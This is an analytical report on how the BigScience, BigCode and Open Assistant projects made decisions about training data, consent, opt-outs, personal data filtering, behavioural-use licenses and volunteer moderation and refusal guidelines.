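The drafters looked for a moral theory that people from many cultures and professions could share. Jernite and colleagues thought utilitarianism, virtue ethics and deontology (the ethics of duty) suited the project badly because each works toward a unified definition of values. They chose the Confucian idea of harmony, in which people with different and even conflicting views confront each other and eventually find a balance. In practice this meant value pluralism, the view that several values matter and none is always less important than the others.

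The contrast with Western philosophy seems overstated, since many Western philosophers are pluralists. One of the charter's footnotes cites "Monism and pluralism about value," a chapter in an Oxford handbook. But the appeal to harmony fit how BigScience wanted to make decisions, by keeping people with different views in the same conversation.

BigScience settled on five "intrinsic" values, which it wanted for their own sake: inclusivity, diversity, reproducibility, openness and responsibility. It called other values "extrinsic," meaning they served the first five and members could replace them. For example, members from different academic fields worked together to promote inclusivity. If this stopped working, BigScience could try something else without reopening the argument about inclusivity.

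A charter like this can list what members should consider, but it helps little when two of its values conflict. In the hardest choices about BLOOM, openness conflicted with responsibility, and the charter does not rank one above the other.

BigScience adopted the final version of its charter through a questionnaire. This fits the workshop's own definition of consensus poorly, because a person who ticks "no" on a form gets no reply. Akiki and colleagues do not say how many members answered or how many disagreed. The charter gives any member who feels at odds with its values a right to object "at appropriate times and places," but does not explain who would hear the objection or what would happen next.

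### Which languages and whose texts

The workshop trained BLOOM on a dataset called ROOTS, 1.6 terabytes of text in 46 human languages and 13 programming languages. Its organizers wanted to avoid the usual approach of downloading huge amounts of web text and cleaning it with software. *BLOOM* (2022) says such methods ignore the needs and rights of the people who wrote the text or whom it describes.

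To choose the languages, members started with eight of the world's most widely spoken and invited fluent speakers to join. On the advice of language communities, they then expanded Swahili to the Niger-Congo family, which covers much of Africa, and Hindi and Urdu to the Indic languages. Finally, they let any three or more fluent participants add another language if they committed to choosing its sources and guiding how the project processed them. Earlier multilingual datasets had relied on software to identify languages, with no speakers to check the results, and often contained something quite different from what their makers intended.

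This rule is clear and fairly generous, and it is unusual because it gives a small group of volunteers the right to change what a model learns. But it favored languages whose speakers had spare time. The charter aimed to cover the world's 20 most spoken languages, yet ROOTS has no Russian, Japanese or German. German was the second most common language in the closing survey, after English, so having German speakers in the workshop was apparently not enough, presumably because no group of them took on the work.

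Being on the list also did not guarantee a language much text. English made up 30 percent of ROOTS, while 21 Niger-Congo languages shared about 0.4 gigabytes, or roughly one part in 4,000 of the corpus. Chitumbuka, a language of Malawi and its neighbors, had 170 kilobytes, less text than most novels. No decision rule could have fixed this quickly, because volunteers could only collect text that was already digital.

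To find sources, BigScience held events with groups such as Masakhane, a network of African language researchers, and Machine Learning Tokyo. Participants described 252 sources in a public catalog, with at least 21 for each language category. Others proposed 456 websites to widen the geographic range. Where possible, the organizers asked specific owners, including the French newspaper *Le Monde*, for permission.

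These and other collected sources supplied 62 percent of the text. The other 38 percent came from OSCAR, a ready-made collection of web pages and the kind of bulk download the organizers had hoped to avoid. *The BigScience ROOTS Corpus* (Laurençon, Saulnier and colleagues, 2023) gives two reasons for including it. Earlier models had relied heavily on web text, so leaving it out would have made BLOOM hard to compare with them. The workshop also had about a third less text than it needed to make the best use of its computing time.

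Laurençon and colleagues acknowledge that this conflicted with their values of consent and privacy, because nobody could identify and ask the writers of all those pages. The same problem affected part of the 62 percent, because much of the Chinese text came from WuDao, another web collection, which participants had picked as a source. So when the organizers say that the community selected a text, they mean that workshop members chose its source, possibly without the writers' knowledge.

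At least one important feature of ROOTS was accidental. A bug in the processing software removed all the code collected from GitHub except programs under the GPL, a share-alike license. BigScience had never decided to train BLOOM on GPL code alone.

The data governance group also had a longer-term plan for an international network of institutions, each of which would look after text from its own region, decide who could use it and honor requests to remove it. BigScience did not manage to set this up before training. It published 223 of the 498 parts of ROOTS, after considering their licenses, privacy risks and agreements with the owners, and asked people who wanted access to commit to the ethical charter. Researchers could apply to study the rest. This was much more cautious than EleutherAI's release of the whole Pile, but it made the dataset harder for outsiders to check.

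### Sexual content and private data

BigScience still had to filter the web pages from OSCAR. It wanted to keep text "written by humans for humans" and remove spam, code and pages that programs had written to attract search engines. Its filters measured, for example, how often a page repeated itself and how many common function words (like "the" and "of") it contained. They removed any page that failed to meet a cutoff.

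Native speakers chose the filter cutoffs for each language. Hugo Laurençon built a tool that showed them which pages each setting would remove, so they did not need to be programmers. The project used OSCAR only for the 13 languages for which it could get native speakers to do this. Laurençon and colleagues name many of these speakers, including Itziar Gonzalez-Dios, who helped set the filters for Basque, and Manan Dey, who helped set them for Bengali.

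The filters removed 5 percent of the Basque pages and 49 percent of the Bengali ones. The Bengali settings were not necessarily too strict, since the original pages may have contained far more spam, but the gap shows how much could depend on the one or two volunteers who chose them. Those volunteers were better qualified than an engineer who could not read Bengali, and BigScience published their settings for anyone to look up. Other Bengali speakers, though, had no obvious way to challenge their choices before training.

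Sexual content was a harder problem. Pornographic spam is very common in web text, but an earlier project's list of banned words had also removed writing by LGBTQ+ people and writing in African American English. BigScience therefore told its native speakers to list only words used solely in a pornographic sense, and to leave out anything with a medical, scientific or everyday meaning. They also had to remove all insults and every word for race or sexual orientation from the list. The software then removed pages on which the listed words were too frequent, about 1 percent of the pages in each language.

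These instructions were a sensible answer to the earlier mistakes, and they are more precise than anything EleutherAI wrote down when it left out Literotica. They also meant that a page of racist abuse could pass the filter. According to *BLOOM*, this was deliberate, because the organizers wanted content to be judged by the people choosing sources, who are more accountable than a filter. That approach works for a newspaper or a parliamentary archive but not for OSCAR, where nobody had chosen the individual websites. As a result, the content of more than a third of ROOTS received very little human judgment.

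Of all their disputes, the organizers describe the one over private data most openly as a strain on their process. They wanted to remove personal details from the OSCAR pages with patterns that match, for example, a run of digits as long as a phone number. Such patterns also catch some harmless numbers, and a model trained on text with few numbers and dates may not learn how people use them. Members of several working groups disagreed about how much to remove. Jernite, Pai and colleagues (2022) call the conversation "lively" in another part of *Social Context of LLMs* and say it tested the workshop's consensus process before the groups settled on a set of patterns.

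In the end the groups removed email addresses, social media handles, computers' network addresses, and identifiers such as phone and credit card numbers. They left years and simple numbers alone, and did not target names or home addresses. They accepted that their patterns would sometimes remove the wrong thing, but applied them only to OSCAR, which they considered the riskiest source.

Some members, led by Huu Nguyen, built a more thorough tool for finding names and other personal details in more than 100 languages. It worked partly by translating a sentence and checking whether the translation gave the same answer. In a two-month event, 55 people wrote or labeled examples in their native languages. BigScience did not use the tool on ROOTS because the dataset was too big, nobody had fully tested how the changes would affect a model, and the computing slot left no time to do so. The groups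 could still discuss which patterns to use.

### From a non-commercial license to a list of banned uses

The organizers wanted researchers everywhere to be able to study BLOOM, including those not involved in making it, but they worried about what others might do with it. They first discussed a non-commercial license, as Jernite, Talat and colleagues (2022) explain in the final part of the series. They dropped the idea because they could not pin down what counted as commercial use, and because whether a use was commercial often had little to do with whether it was harmful. For example, a small business that uses a model to translate its menus does almost no harm, while a government office could do a lot of damage with one without making any money.

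They chose to ban particular uses instead. The idea came from *Behavioral Use Licensing for Responsible AI* (2020), which proposed that developers write limits on use into their licenses so that they could legally enforce their ethical principles. Danish Contractor, the paper's lead author, joined BigScience and worked on the license with Carlos Muñoz Ferrandis, a lawyer at Hugging Face.

The drafters took some of the banned uses from BLOOM's model card, a document that describes what a model is for and where it fails. People from several working groups had written the card together, mostly in live sessions, and discussed likely misuses as they went. The drafters also drew on participants' opinions, scientific evidence and the European Union's AI Act, then a draft. They ended up with 13 restrictions, including bans on using BLOOM to give medical advice or to predict for the police whether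 someone will commit a crime.

The organizers describe a questionnaire on the charter but none on the license. Participants' opinions had some influence on the list, but it is unclear how the drafters weighed them or whether anyone argued for a shorter list. After publication, Yacine Jernite opened a public thread for feedback.

BigScience published the license on May 19, 2022, about two months before the model. It lets anyone use, change, share and sell BLOOM without paying a fee, as long as they follow the restrictions and pass them on to their own users. The restrictions apply only to the trained model and models made from it. BigScience released BLOOM's source code under Apache 2.0, which has no such restrictions.

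The license soon spread beyond BLOOM. Stability AI adapted it for Stable Diffusion, a popular image generator, and in August 2022 BigScience published a general version for use with any model. BigCode later based its own license on that version. *On the Standardization of Behavioral Use Clauses and Their Adoption* (2024) examined the licenses of more than 170,000 model repositories and found that restrictions on use were becoming more common. It also found so many versions of these restrictions that it called for standard clauses to avoid confusing users. In this sense the license has been BigScience's most lasting decision, although the workshop itself wound down within weeks of publishing it.

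### Whether anyone can enforce it

The BLOOM license's bans on certain uses are hard to enforce. *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (2023) points out that nobody can fully monitor what people do with a model they have downloaded. The license reserves a right to restrict misuse "remotely or otherwise," but BigScience has no practical way to switch off a copy on somebody else's computer.

It is also unclear who would bring a case. The license names "the participants of BigScience" as the licensor (BigScience, 2022). That could mean more than a thousand people in dozens of countries, who never formed a legal entity. Perhaps a court would let Hugging Face or a few main contributors act for the others, but a user who broke the rules would have plenty of grounds to contest their standing before the court considered the misuse.

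Kyle Mitchell, an American lawyer who writes about software licenses, found similar gaps in the almost identical general version. In *Open RAIL-M Is More Unclear Than Scary*, Mitchell (2023) imagines that a company improves a BigScience model and someone uses the company's version to harass him online. He cannot tell from the license whether he or BigScience could sue the harasser, or whether the company would have to. The license requires people who pass on the model to include an enforceable ban, but it does not clearly require them to enforce it.

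Mitchell thinks the license could have been stronger if it had required later developers to enforce the bans and report suspected violations, and had given victims a right to sue. He suspects the license as written was partly a way for its makers to express their concern. But he allows that a credible legal threat can work surprisingly well, at least against people who read licenses and can be found and held to account, so a hospital is much more likely to obey than an anonymous harasser.

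The RAIL Initiative's *BigScience Open RAIL-M License*, a guide by license authors Muñoz Ferrandis and Contractor, mostly treats enforcement as optional. It leaves enforcement to whoever releases a model and argues that the bans deter misuse even if nobody enforces them. It invites people with a harmless use that falls under a ban to ask the licensor for an exception. That is reasonable advice when the licensor is a company, but with BLOOM it is hard to know whom to ask. At least one person asked on BLOOM's public page whether they could generate sample disinformation for research.

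Everyone who shares a version of the model must include the same restrictions. Muñoz Ferrandis (2023) argues in *Responsible AI Licenses* that this lets each of them enforce the restrictions, which could over time become a norm that people follow without being sued. He compares this to the GPL, whose rules many programmers respect as a custom of their community.

He did some of this work himself. Hugging Face's record of his activity shows that he opened a discussion on the page of a model called Beatles_Poetry because its license had left out BLOOM's restrictions. A polite reminder like this takes almost no effort and may be the most realistic kind of enforcement for a volunteer project. But it only addresses license terms missing from a public page, not what people do with the model in private.

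It is still unclear whether the norm has taken hold. Three years after BLOOM's release, it was much easier to count the models that carried the bans than the people who obeyed them. *New Tools are Needed for Tracking Adherence* (2025), which supports these licenses, argues that the field lacks tools to check whether users comply and needs more research on how well the licenses work.

### The open-source objection

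Many people in the open-source movement object to the license for a different reason. Under the standard definition, maintained by the nonprofit Open Source Initiative, an open-source license may not forbid use of a program in a particular field. A license that bans using a model for medical advice fails this test, however good the reasons for the ban.

The Open Source Initiative included BLOOM in its work on a definition of open-source AI, but it did not rule on the license. It asked a small working group, which included Contractor, what a person would need to use, study, modify and share the model. The Open Source Initiative's *Report from BLOOM working group* scores each part of the system for these purposes. Training data, for example, scored 5 for studying BLOOM but only 1 for sharing it. Some scores are puzzling. The model's weights got a 1 for use, although nobody can run a model without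 them.

A commenter on the report asked why the group had included BLOOM, arguing that its license was proprietary and so the model was too, regardless of any decision about its training data. The reply was that the review covered systems whose makers described them as open, as BLOOM's makers did. This explains why the review included BLOOM, but it does not answer the objection.

In an entry in the OECD's *Catalogue of Tools & Metrics for Trustworthy AI*, the license's drafters argue that an open license does nothing to make people use a model responsibly, and that openness and responsible use can conflict but are not mutually exclusive. Muñoz Ferrandis adds that an ordinary open-source license implies that the developer does not care what users do, though he admits this is a bit of a caricature. He also claims that such licenses cannot be used for AI because they were not written with models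 in mind, but EleutherAI had already released GPT-NeoX-20B under Apache 2.0.

The two sides are partly arguing about different things. The critics are right that BLOOM is not open source in the established sense. The authors reply with reasons why a model should not be fully open source, which is a separate and harder question. They then made the disagreement over words worse. People kept asking whether they could share BLOOM and their own versions of it, so in August 2022 the RAIL Initiative started calling licenses of this kind "Open RAIL," using "open" to mean that anyone could get the model free and pass it on. The name distinguished BLOOM from models such as Meta's OPT-175, which the company licensed only for research, but it also applied the word "open" to a license that does not meet a strict reading of the open-source definition.

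## BigCode: a steering committee and the right to opt out

BigCode trained language models that write code, mostly on programs that strangers had posted on GitHub, a website where programmers share their work. Harm de Vries of ServiceNow, a business software company, and Thomas Wolf of Hugging Face came up with the idea in Utrecht while discussing a successor to BigScience. The two companies signed a collaboration agreement and announced the project in September 2022. BigCode published a dataset called The Stack and two generations of models, StarCoder in May 2023 and StarCoder2 in February 2024.

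Members of BigCode wrote nearly every account of how the project made decisions. The objections come mostly from programmers outside the project, who posted them in public threads.

### Who could join and who broke ties

Anyone could join EleutherAI's server, but BigCode wanted people with a professional research background and time to contribute. Hughes and colleagues write that BigCode generally expected applicants to belong to a research organization at a university or company, though it also invited outside experts to some discussions. By May 2023 it had 675 participants in 62 countries.

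This rule kept out many of the people whose code BigCode used. A hobbyist who had spent ten years on a GitHub project could ask BigCode to remove it, but probably couldn't have joined the group that discussed what consent should mean.

Members could join any working group and take part in its decisions. If a group could not settle a disagreement, its lead held another discussion, and if that failed, the steering committee broke the tie. De Vries and Leandro von Werra of Hugging Face led the committee, and the core team that supported them came from their two companies. The committee set the research strategy and had to approve any new working group.

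BigScience had a looser arrangement, in which groups that were stuck could ask a core organizer to decide. Hughes and colleagues describe no dispute that reached BigCode's committee, so it is hard to tell how the committee would have treated members who disagreed with the companies.

Such disputes may have been rare because the companies had made some of the biggest decisions before anyone else joined. A ServiceNow team had already spent months collecting code. Applicants learned from the membership form that the models would carry a Responsible AI License, and BigCode's *How we manage IP* applies this requirement to every model the project makes. Members could help write the license, but they had little chance of getting the models released under Apache 2.0 instead.

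Volunteers had a clearer influence on the quality of the data. In *StarCoder*, Li, Ben Allal and colleagues (2023) describe how 18 volunteers looked through samples of 300 file types to check that people had written the code. BigCode then dropped 36 of these types. The training data, like BLOOM's, had at least one accidental feature, the omission of Apple's programming language, Swift.

### Which licenses counted as permission

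ServiceNow downloaded 137 million repositories, the folders where programmers keep their projects. BigCode kept only code under permissive licenses, about a tenth of the total, reasoning that people who choose such a license usually want others to reuse their work.

BigCode left out code under the GPL and other share-alike (copyleft) licenses. Kocetkov, Li and colleagues (2022) explain in *The Stack* that the copyleft community had strongly objected to training models on such code, fearing that the models and the code they produce would violate the licenses.

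The first version of The Stack contained some copyleft code because Kocetkov and colleagues had counted three licenses, the MPL, LGPL and EPL, as permissive. They learned only after their experiments that these are weaker forms of copyleft. They removed the code from the next version and adopted the Blue Oak Council's list of permissive licenses.

Leaving out so much code hurt performance. Kocetkov and colleagues trained small models on Python code and gave them 100 tries at each of 164 programming problems. A model trained on code under any license, or none, solved 45.5 percent of them, while one trained only on permissively licensed code solved 36 percent. But the second model did about as well as an OpenAI model of similar size, so BigCode could reasonably conclude that it could do without the other code.

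Hughes and colleagues also write that BigCode kept only code whose licenses have no attribution clause, because a model cannot reliably credit the people whose code it learned from. This seems to be a mistake. The two most common licenses in The Stack, MIT and Apache 2.0, require people who pass on the code to keep its copyright notice, and the dataset's terms require users to follow attribution clauses. Many programmers had therefore made credit a condition of reuse, and BigCode could not guarantee that its models would meet that condition. As a partial remedy, it built a search tool that lets users check whether generated code matches the training data.

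### How a programmer gets code removed

BigCode let programmers opt out of having their code used for training, even if their licenses permitted its use, because many had chosen those licenses before language models could write code.

To opt out, a programmer enters her GitHub username in an online tool called "Am I in The Stack?", which lists any of her repositories in the dataset. If she finds some, she follows a link that prepares a removal request on GitHub. She can ask BigCode to remove all or some of her repositories, along with her comments in discussion threads. Her GitHub login shows that she owns them. BigCode's *Datasets* explains that the project then leaves her code out of the next version and records the request so that the code stays out of later ones.

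Only a repository's owner can opt its code out, so someone who wrote half the code in another person's repository cannot withdraw that half. BigCode chose this rule because GitHub also gives owners control over what happens in a repository.

BigCode planned to publish a new version of The Stack every three months, and said it would stop distributing the dataset in its current form if it could no longer maintain it. Everyone who downloads the dataset must agree to switch to the latest usable version, but BigCode describes no way of checking whether they do. By May 2023 people had downloaded The Stack 50,200 times.

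A successful opt-out request does not cover copies of the program that other people have put in their own repositories, as an open license allows. It also does not change models already trained on the code.

New models can also be trained on old versions of a dataset. *EngGPT2* (2026) used a processed version of The Stack that reflected only the opt-out requests BigCode had received by February 9, 2023, so code from someone who opted out that March could still have been used to train a model released three years later.

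### How many people asked

Nine people opted out before the first deadline in 2022, according to *SantaCoder* (2023), a paper on an early BigCode model. They owned 299 repositories, but 161 of these had never been in The Stack because they had no permissive license. By the time BigCode processed the data for StarCoder, 44 people had opted out.

For StarCoder2, BigCode set a new opt-out deadline of November 20, 2023. *StarCoder 2 and The Stack v2* (Lozhkov, Li and colleagues, 2024) reports that BigCode then removed 1,561 repositories belonging to 91 users and organizations.

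The number of requests has since grown to nearly 40 times the 44 that BigCode reported for StarCoder. Ecosyste.ms' *GitHub / bigcode-project issue stats* counts 1,664 requests in the project's public queue, and a commenter on Hugging Face put the number at more than 1,700. Neither figure has a date, and some people may have filed more than once.

Even 1,700 is tiny for a dataset drawn from millions of repositories, but it doesn't show that everyone else agreed, because most of them had probably never heard of The Stack. BigCode announced StarCoder2's training in a post on X and updated its tool, so a programmer who didn't follow the project could easily have missed the deadline.

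In early 2023, BigCode members held interviews and workshops with 50 people to learn how they felt about models learning from their permissively licensed work. Most felt neutral or positive, and none of those interviewed wanted to opt out. But BigCode recruited participants through the Alan Turing Institute, a British research center, and at events about open data and the internet, where people are likely to be friendlier to the idea than the average programmer.

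Some people who opted out thought BigCode should have asked first, or that it was unfair to use their work without paying. Others worried that they could be held liable if someone traced a model's output back to them. A few thought their code was too bad to learn from.

### The case for asking first

Part of the argument about permission took place on The Stack's page, in a thread called *Opt-out form*. The user ghisvail wrote that the dataset should have been opt-in from the start, and asked how he was supposed to tell everyone who trains a model not to use his code. He suggested something like robots.txt, a file in which website owners tell automated visitors which pages to avoid.

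Clément Delangue, Hugging Face's chief executive, replied that The Stack was a practical compromise, big enough to train very good models and more open and "consensual" than the usual practice of secretly copying everything on GitHub. He liked the idea of an opt-in dataset and a robots.txt for code, and asked whether anyone would lead the work.

Ghisvail answered that consent means permission, which he had never given. When Delangue asked whether he would prefer companies to train on his code in secret, he called this a false dichotomy, because BigCode could also have asked for permission.

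Ghisvail was right that secret copying is a poor standard of comparison. Asking a critic to build the alternative himself was also somewhat unfair, since Hugging Face had staff working on the dataset. His robots.txt idea was good because it would let a programmer opt out once instead of checking every new dataset. The Swiss model project Apertus later applied a similar rule to web pages.

The best argument for BigCode's opt-out approach is that asking every owner for permission would have been very hard. Li and colleagues make the same point about explicit consent in general. Most owners would probably not have answered, and a dataset made only from the code of those who did might have been too small to train a useful model. But BigCode could have tested this by building a small opt-in dataset and measuring how much worse the models became, much as it had done for licenses.

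Another commenter in the thread made a more careful case against calling The Stack consensual. They accepted that Apache 2.0 gives permission under copyright, but noted that the license was about 20 years old. In medical research, they argued, consent counts only if people understand the likely consequences. Programmers who chose an older license had no chance to understand them, and the common licenses still don't let programmers allow ordinary reuse while refusing training. The commenter hoped Hugging Face would help design licenses that do.

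The opt-out also worked much more slowly than BigCode had planned. AverseABFun complained on Hugging Face, in *Legal issue(s)*, that the first request in the queue had gone unanswered for more than a year. The changelog in BigCode's *Dataset Card for The Stack* supports the complaint. Version 1.2 left out the code of people who had opted out by February 9, 2023, and the next update listed, version 1.3, removed repositories whose owners had opted out before July 29, 2026. BigCode applied some requests to its second dataset in the meantime, but for more than three years it kept distributing the original one without updating it.

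Version 1.3 did go further than the requests in one respect, by also removing repositories from users and organizations that had left GitHub.

### Personal data and malicious code

Programmers often leave email addresses, passwords and access keys in their code by accident. BigScience had a tool for finding such details but ran out of time to use it. BigCode put the work on its main schedule and paid for help.

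BigCode hired 1,399 people in 35 countries through Toloka, an online piecework company, to mark private information in 12,000 files. Hugging Face spent $39,000 on their pay. BigCode recruited only in countries where its hourly rate of $7.30 would buy at least as much as $16.50 in the United States, the highest state minimum wage at the time. It then trained a model on the marked files to find names, email addresses, keys, passwords and IP addresses.

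This detector scored 90 percent on a measure that combines how much of the private information it finds with how often its detections are correct. It did better than simple pattern matching, especially on secret keys. BigCode used it to mask private details before training StarCoder.

BigCode masked email addresses, keys and passwords only in the version of The Stack it prepared for training. The original dataset may still contain them, and its page asks researchers not to use them for spam. Masking protects people from a model that repeats their passwords, but anyone who downloads the original dataset can still look for them.

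BigCode was slower to deal with malicious code. Kocetkov and colleagues removed a handful of repositories that had set off a security tool, but warned users that they had not scanned the whole dataset. Before training StarCoder, the project removed 654 files that Hugging Face's scanner had marked as unsafe. For StarCoder2, it ran an antivirus program over the code and related text and removed 59,442 files, about one in 11,000.

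An antivirus program can find known malware but does not stop a model from writing insecure programs. Lozhkov and colleagues gave the largest StarCoder2 model tasks where it is easy to introduce a security flaw, and 39 percent of its working answers contained the flaw. The earlier StarCoderBase model did slightly better, at 36 percent.

### What users of StarCoder may not do

Thirteen people, including de Vries, von Werra and several veterans of the BLOOM license, adapted BigScience's license for BigCode's models. Like the original, the new version, called OpenRAIL-M, bans only certain uses. Among other things, people may not use the models to:

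- break any applicable law
- make or spread malware
- spread provably false information in order to harm someone
- publish machine-written code or text without saying that a machine wrote it
- impersonate people in order to deceive

The ban on malware was new. The other restrictions broadly follow BigScience's approach, and some have little to do with code. BigCode kept them because someone could retrain StarCoder for other tasks.

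BigCode says plainly in its answers to common questions that this license is not open source by the standard definition. That avoided some of the confusion BigScience had caused by using the word "open". BigCode justifies deciding what is appropriate by saying that people who make a model should do as much as they can to prevent harm from it. This is a fair reason to have some restrictions, but it doesn't explain why these 13 authors were the right people to choose them.

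BigCode also made the license easier for companies to use by letting them rewrite the bans to fit their own contracts, as long as the new wording serves the same purpose. The license also drops BigScience's rule that users must make reasonable efforts to run the latest version of a model. So if BigCode had retrained StarCoder without the code of people who later opted out, nobody would have had to switch to the new model.

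Enforcement is as difficult as it was for BLOOM, and BigCode admits that StarCoder has no built-in way to restrict its use.

### Code with no license

For the second version of The Stack, BigCode worked with Software Heritage, a nonprofit that tries to archive all the world's source code. BigCode also changed its rule on licenses, so The Stack v2 includes both permissively licensed files and files for which the project found no license.

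Programmers who publish code without a license keep all rights to it by default. Visitors can read the code on GitHub, but they have no general permission to copy and redistribute it. BigCode had argued earlier that programmers showed they welcomed reuse by their choice of license, but this argument does not apply to people who chose none.

Lozhkov and colleagues do not explain the change where they describe it. The likely reason is the amount of this code, since Kocetkov and colleagues had found no license in more than 80 percent of repositories. Lozhkov and colleagues do say that BigCode continued to leave out copyleft code because it was unclear what the copyleft community wanted and the amount of code was fairly small.

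The decision oddly excluded code from developers who had allowed reuse on certain conditions but included code from developers who had given no permission. The copyleft community had objected loudly and as a group, while people who never added a license have no organization to speak for them. The decision is hard to reconcile with Lozhkov and colleagues' statement that at BigCode "priority in decision-making has always yielded to the more responsible option."

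Several programmers complained on the dataset's page. In *Legal issue(s)*, valknight, who had never licensed the code for their personal website, asked BigCode to stop distributing it. Cirr objected there that The Stack v2 included licensed code without the required license texts. Both got a link to the opt-out form in reply. The form would at best remove their code from the next version, and it did not address whether BigCode had the right to use that code.

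Another programmer, arborelia, had opted out and reported in *Legal issue(s)* that arborelia's code was gone from version 2.1 but Hugging Face still distributed version 2.0.1. The complaint was reasonable, because everyone else had to update under BigCode's terms. Arborelia also objected that BigCode had trained StarCoder2 on the older version. That was harder to fix, since BigCode had closed its list of removals in November 2023 and most requests probably came later.

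One complaint, also titled *Legal issue(s)*, targeted Software Heritage too. According to the complaint, the archive had lost its right to copy permissively licensed code by ignoring the license conditions, and offering an opt-out is no defense to copyright infringement. BigCode had obtained much of the data under a license from Software Heritage, but an archive cannot grant rights that belong to the programmers.

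The 2025 ruling on Anthropic's use of books does not settle whether anyone may redistribute this code, because code posted publicly on GitHub is not pirated in the same sense.

Hugging Face's own code team kept the rule despite the complaints, and The Stack v3, which it published in 2026, again includes files with no license. *Fresh Data for Coding Models* reports that the team copied the code directly from GitHub instead of taking it from the Software Heritage archive, though it still used the archive's records to find repositories. Version 2 only listed the files, and users had to fetch them from the archive. Hugging Face now distributes the unlicensed code directly, because version 3 contains the files.

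Hugging Face says it applies opt-outs before each release and masks personal details in the version meant for training. It also offers the full collection, more than 110 terabytes, unmasked. Hugging Face's *The Stack v3* warns that the unmasked collection may include passwords and keys, and makes users responsible for removing them.

The new version restarted the argument about permission, this time among contributors to NixOS, a free operating system. In *Opt out of HuggingFace's "The Stack"*, one of them asked the organization to withdraw its repositories, because he could not withdraw his own contributions. Others replied that he had agreed to any use when he contributed under the MIT license. He answered that the license requires a copyright notice, which he did not expect models to provide. Another contributor wanted to keep the code in the dataset so that models would get better at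 helping people use NixOS, and put the question on the agenda of NixOS's own steering committee.

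## Open Assistant: volunteers write and rank a chatbot's answers

Open Assistant was a volunteer project to build a free alternative to ChatGPT, the chatbot OpenAI released in November 2022. LAION's *Open Replication of ChatGPT* explains that the project started soon afterward on two Discord servers. One belonged to LAION, which became the project's host, and the other to Yannic Kilcher, who makes YouTube videos about machine learning. *We Need Your Help!* (Kilcher, Köpf and colleagues, 2023), a call for volunteers issued that February, lists four founders: Kilcher, Andreas Köpf (who led the team), Huu Nguyen and Christoph Schuhmann.

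Open Assistant took models that others had published and fine-tuned them on conversations its volunteers wrote. Because it did not pretrain a model, most of its decisions were about how a chatbot should answer people and what it should refuse. It told its volunteers beforehand that they were writing for a public dataset, whereas many programmers never knew that BigCode was using their work.

*OpenAssistant Conversations* (Kilcher, von Rütte and colleagues, 2023) is the fullest account of the project. It includes the volunteers' guidelines, the website's settings and the results of a survey, but contains almost nothing about internal disagreements. The sharpest criticism comes from a public thread about how the project ended.

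### Writing and reviewing messages

More than 13,500 people completed over 625,000 small tasks on the project's website. One person wrote an opening prompt, another answered it as the assistant, and someone else might continue as the user. Several people could reply to the same message, so a conversation branched like a tree. If a volunteer left after a single task, others could continue the conversation.

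Writing prompts was so popular with volunteers that the site held a lottery to decide which ones would be answered. Of the 66,497 conversation trees in the dataset, 52,159 were single prompts still waiting in the lottery.

Other volunteers then reviewed each message. The team changed the settings along the way, and those in the paper required three reviews for every prompt and reply. Reviewers marked spam, hate speech, sexual content, personal details and text in the wrong language, and could rate qualities such as politeness and creativity. The site's threshold for accepting a message was 0.6, so presumably two of the three reviewers had to approve it.

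The site automatically deleted a reply with more than four red flags. If the flagged message was an opening prompt, the whole tree stopped. A tree also stopped if more than 25 people skipped replying to one of its messages.

Human moderators checked messages that reviewers had marked as breaking the guidelines. A "Trollboard" ranked users by the complaints and downvotes they had received, so that moderators knew whom to check first. It took at least five volunteers to delete a reply by flagging it, but a single moderator could delete one message or everything a person had written, at the moderator's own discretion. Kilcher and colleagues describe no way to appeal.

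Volunteers earned points for their tasks, and the top scorers appeared on public leaderboards. Volunteers earned more for replies that others ranked highly and could lose points for replies that others voted down. This scoring probably encouraged careful work, but it also rewarded people for writing what other volunteers liked. The guidelines called for concise replies, but a progress bar under the website's text box encouraged longer ones.

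The team banned people who pasted in answers from ChatGPT and deleted their contributions. It also searched for telltale phrases such as "as a large language model," but acknowledged that it could not catch everything.

To check the moderation, Kilcher and colleagues ran Detoxify, a program that scores text for toxicity, on 74,781 messages in five languages. Volunteers and moderators had deleted 3,422 of them. The deleted messages averaged 1.965 percent for obscenity, compared with 0.574 percent for the rest. For sexually explicit content, the averages were 1.39 and 0.177 percent.

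The deleted messages scored higher than the kept ones in all six of the program's categories, which Kilcher and colleagues say demonstrates that moderation was effective. The scores are some evidence of that, but averages don't show how many harmless messages the moderators deleted or how many abusive ones they missed. The deleted messages still scored low overall, so people probably removed many of them for other reasons, such as factual errors or bad grammar. Some disappeared only because they came after a deleted message in the same conversation.

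### Warn people first, refuse as little as possible

Kilcher and colleagues took inspiration from "informed consent," the medical principle that patients should understand a treatment's risks and then choose for themselves. They wanted the assistant to warn people about dangerous activities, admit its own weaknesses and let them decide, rather than reject whole categories of request. It was still supposed to refuse requests for illegal or highly inappropriate content.

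LAION's *Guidelines* turned this approach into instructions for the people writing replies, who were not to "dodge a question, unless it violates a guideline." On subjects like medicine, law and chemistry, they had to explain the dangers, say that a language model makes mistakes, and tell the user to ask a professional before acting. If a user asked for an opinion, the reply had to give "at least 2 common viewpoints" without presenting any as the assistant's own. If the user insisted, the reply should explain that the assistant had no personal opinions by default.

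Open Assistant also banned replies that encouraged violence, pedophilia or violations of other people's rights, or that revealed anyone's private information. Replies could not include information a user might use for self-harm if there was "plausible suspicion" that this was the user's aim.

Suppose someone asks how much of a common painkiller is dangerous. A volunteer would normally answer, add a warning and suggest talking to a doctor. But if the user had sounded desperate earlier in the conversation, the volunteer should leave out the amount. The guidelines do not define plausible suspicion, so the volunteer writing the reply had to judge whether there was any, and the reviewers had to decide whether they agreed.

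The guidelines also banned text that broke the law in Germany, the UK, the US or the volunteer's own country. This was sensible, since volunteers could get into trouble for what they wrote, but taken literally, it gave every volunteer's government some influence over the answers. A volunteer in a country where insulting the king is a crime could not write a frank answer about him, even though most of the assistant's users would live elsewhere.

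Kilcher and colleagues say their trained models followed the guidelines closely. They give no figures for this and report no test of what the models would refuse.

### What happens when nobody writes harmful prompts

The guidelines told people playing the user not to make requests that left the assistant with "no other choice but to refuse," but gave no reason. The rule may have been meant to save effort, since a volunteer writing a refusal could have spent the time answering a real question.

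Models learn to refuse mostly from examples in which a user asks for something harmful and the assistant declines. If volunteers followed the rule, the dataset had very few plainly harmful requests, but plenty of risky, legitimate questions with careful answers. It might include a question about how to open a lock, answered with a warning, but no refusal to help with a burglary. A model trained on it could easily learn to help with everything and add a warning.

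The bans in the guidelines therefore mattered less than they appear to, because they mostly covered replies to requests that other volunteers had been asked not to make. Rankers would also seldom have had to choose between a refusal and a harmful answer, so the dataset contains little evidence of when they would have preferred a refusal.

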